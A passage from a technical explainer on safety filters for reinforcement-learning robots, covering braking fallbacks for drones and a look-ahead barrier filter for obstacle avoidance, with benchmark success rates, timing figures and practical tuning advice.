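A drone that flies in three dimensions has about twelve state variables, and describing its safe set may take too much computation. The layer can still run the stopping check on each proposal and switch to a braking controller if the proposal fails. The flat-drone results suggest that this costs little return:

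| Algorithm | Uniform replacement with penalty | Fallback with penalty | Interventions, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.28 | −0.31 | 8% |
| TD3 | −0.21 | −0.20 | 5% |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.17 | 4% |

The fallback also has a predictable computing time, because the layer doesn't search for a replacement. At 50 commands per second, the policy's computation, the check and the switch have to fit into 20 milliseconds together. The engineer should choose the penalty weight by comparing a few values, then test the policy in simulation with the layer off if the layer could fail.

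### A robot steering past obstacles

A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has a non-convex set of safe movements, and the set changes whenever its sensors detect something new. Its best action is often close to the boundary of this set, because the shortest route passes near the obstacles. Random replacement works poorly here because a random turn can undo progress. A filter that looks ahead and projects the proposed action onto the safe set is more promising.

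The filter of Cinun and Hu shows how to do this without describing the whole set. The policy proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate ten times per second. The filter predicts what would happen if the robot slowed to a stop, and measures the distance to obstacles along 120 laser rays at 20 future moments. This gives 2,400 safety margins hᵢ. With the current margins, the command limits and a condition on the final state, the filter combines them into one smooth minimum, which in simplified form is

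h = −(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κhᵢ)

The value of h never exceeds the smallest margin, so if h is at least zero, every margin is too. A larger κ brings h closer to the smallest margin. The barrier condition on h is a single linear constraint, so the filter can project with the half-space formula instead of a solver. The exact Jacobian then removes only one direction from the gradient, even when several obstacles are close. The drawback is that the filter rejects some safe commands.

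Looking ahead improved both success rates and learning speed. On the maps with a medium change, policies with this filter succeeded in 88.6 percent of episodes, compared with 48.4 percent for a closed-form filter that considered only the current state. Training with this filter also reached 90 percent success in about 31 percent fewer steps than SAC without a filter. A version that used a solver for the same constraint learned about as fast, so most of the gain in learning speed comes from looking ahead.

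For one robot, the closed-form filter took 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, while a solver with all the separate constraints took 30.5 milliseconds. Both would fit into a tenth of a second. For a batch of 100 robots, the filter still took 2.5 milliseconds but the solver took 2.5 seconds, so the filter's speed matters most in training. An engineer would still have to measure the speed on the robot's own computer.

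The safety layer should stay on. Without it, success fell only from 99.7 to 95.1 percent, but that was on maps the agent had trained on. The engineer should start with the exact Jacobian and no penalty, then test a small penalty on unfamiliar maps. If the filter isn't differentiable, the simplest alternative is to treat it as part of the environment.

Even with the filter on, the robot collided, fell or touched the outer wall in 38.6 percent of episodes on the hardest maps. The real robot succeeded in 73.3 percent of trials on one layout and 76.7 percent on another, with 30 trials on each. The safety proof covers a simplified, continuous model and checks the stopping path only at selected moments. A robot working near people would therefore need an independent emergency stop as well as this filter.
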